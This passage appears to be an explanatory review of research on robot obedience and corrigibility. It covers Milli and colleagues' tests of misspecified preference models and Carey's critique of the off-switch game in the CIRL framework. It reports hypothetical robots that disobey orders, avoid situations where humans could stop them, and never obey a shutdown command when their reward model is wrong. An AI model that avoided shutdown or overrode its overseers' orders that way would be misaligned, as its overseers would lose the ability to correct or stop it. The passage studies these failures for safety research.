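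A wrong model can reverse this result. Milli and colleagues tested robots whose models of the human's preferences had too few features or too many. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the true model, and still did better than if they had always obeyed. Robots with missing features obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. For example, if a robot's model only allows the value of a drink to rise or fall with its size, the robot will pour the largest or smallest cup even when its owner orders a medium one.

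A wrong β did not change the actions of a robot that had no prior belief and used the reward function that best fitted the orders, because a wrong β only rescales the rewards the robot infers. A wrong β could change the actions of a robot that averaged over its full belief, since β determines how strongly orders count against the prior. The robot without a prior is also more obedient at the start, because it follows the first order whenever some reward function in its model would make that order the best choice.

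Milli and colleagues use this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first several orders, fits a reward function to each one separately, and checks whether it would then have followed that order. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying permanently. With ten initial orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and about as well when none were. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

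### When the reward function contains an error

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot's uncertainty protects people from an error only if it covers that error. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game.

In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action in both cases. It may learn from an order to stop which case it is in, but it will still choose the risky action. There is a 5 per cent chance that the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average value. The remaining 95 per cent can contribute at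 most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and stop the robot if it disobeys. This earns 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

Hard-coding fails if the robot can avoid situations where the human could stop it, and the faulty robot has a reason to do so. A large reward for shutting down would make even a working robot switch itself off. Compensating the robot for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down removes most of the incentive to avoid the switch, but the robot would still avoid it for even a trivial benefit, such as reusing its parts.

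The earlier theorems don't rule out these failures because they assume that the robot's belief is correct given the evidence. Carey also argues that the test for missing features would not catch every error. Suppose a robot cannot tell two actions apart, and always performs the worse one when it means to perform either. It will seem to predict its owner's orders perfectly, pass the test, and keep performing the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will never obey an order to shut down.

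Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the effects of a wrong model to future work. Carey still thinks their framework could describe a robot with a small, verified shutdown module that the robot has no incentive to remove, even when the rest of its model is wrong, though he does not show how to build one.

Forcing the agent to defer leads to worse results on average when its model is sound. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident that an action is good, the teacher errs 20 per cent of the time, and the stakes are again 10 either way. If the agent's confidence is justified, making it defer loses 1 on average. If only half of the actions it is this confident about are good, making it defer gains 3. The designer should then enforce deference if the model has more than a 25 per cent chance of being faulty. The designer has to estimate that chance independently, because an agent like Carey's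 faulty robot does not allow for the possibility that its reward function is wrong.
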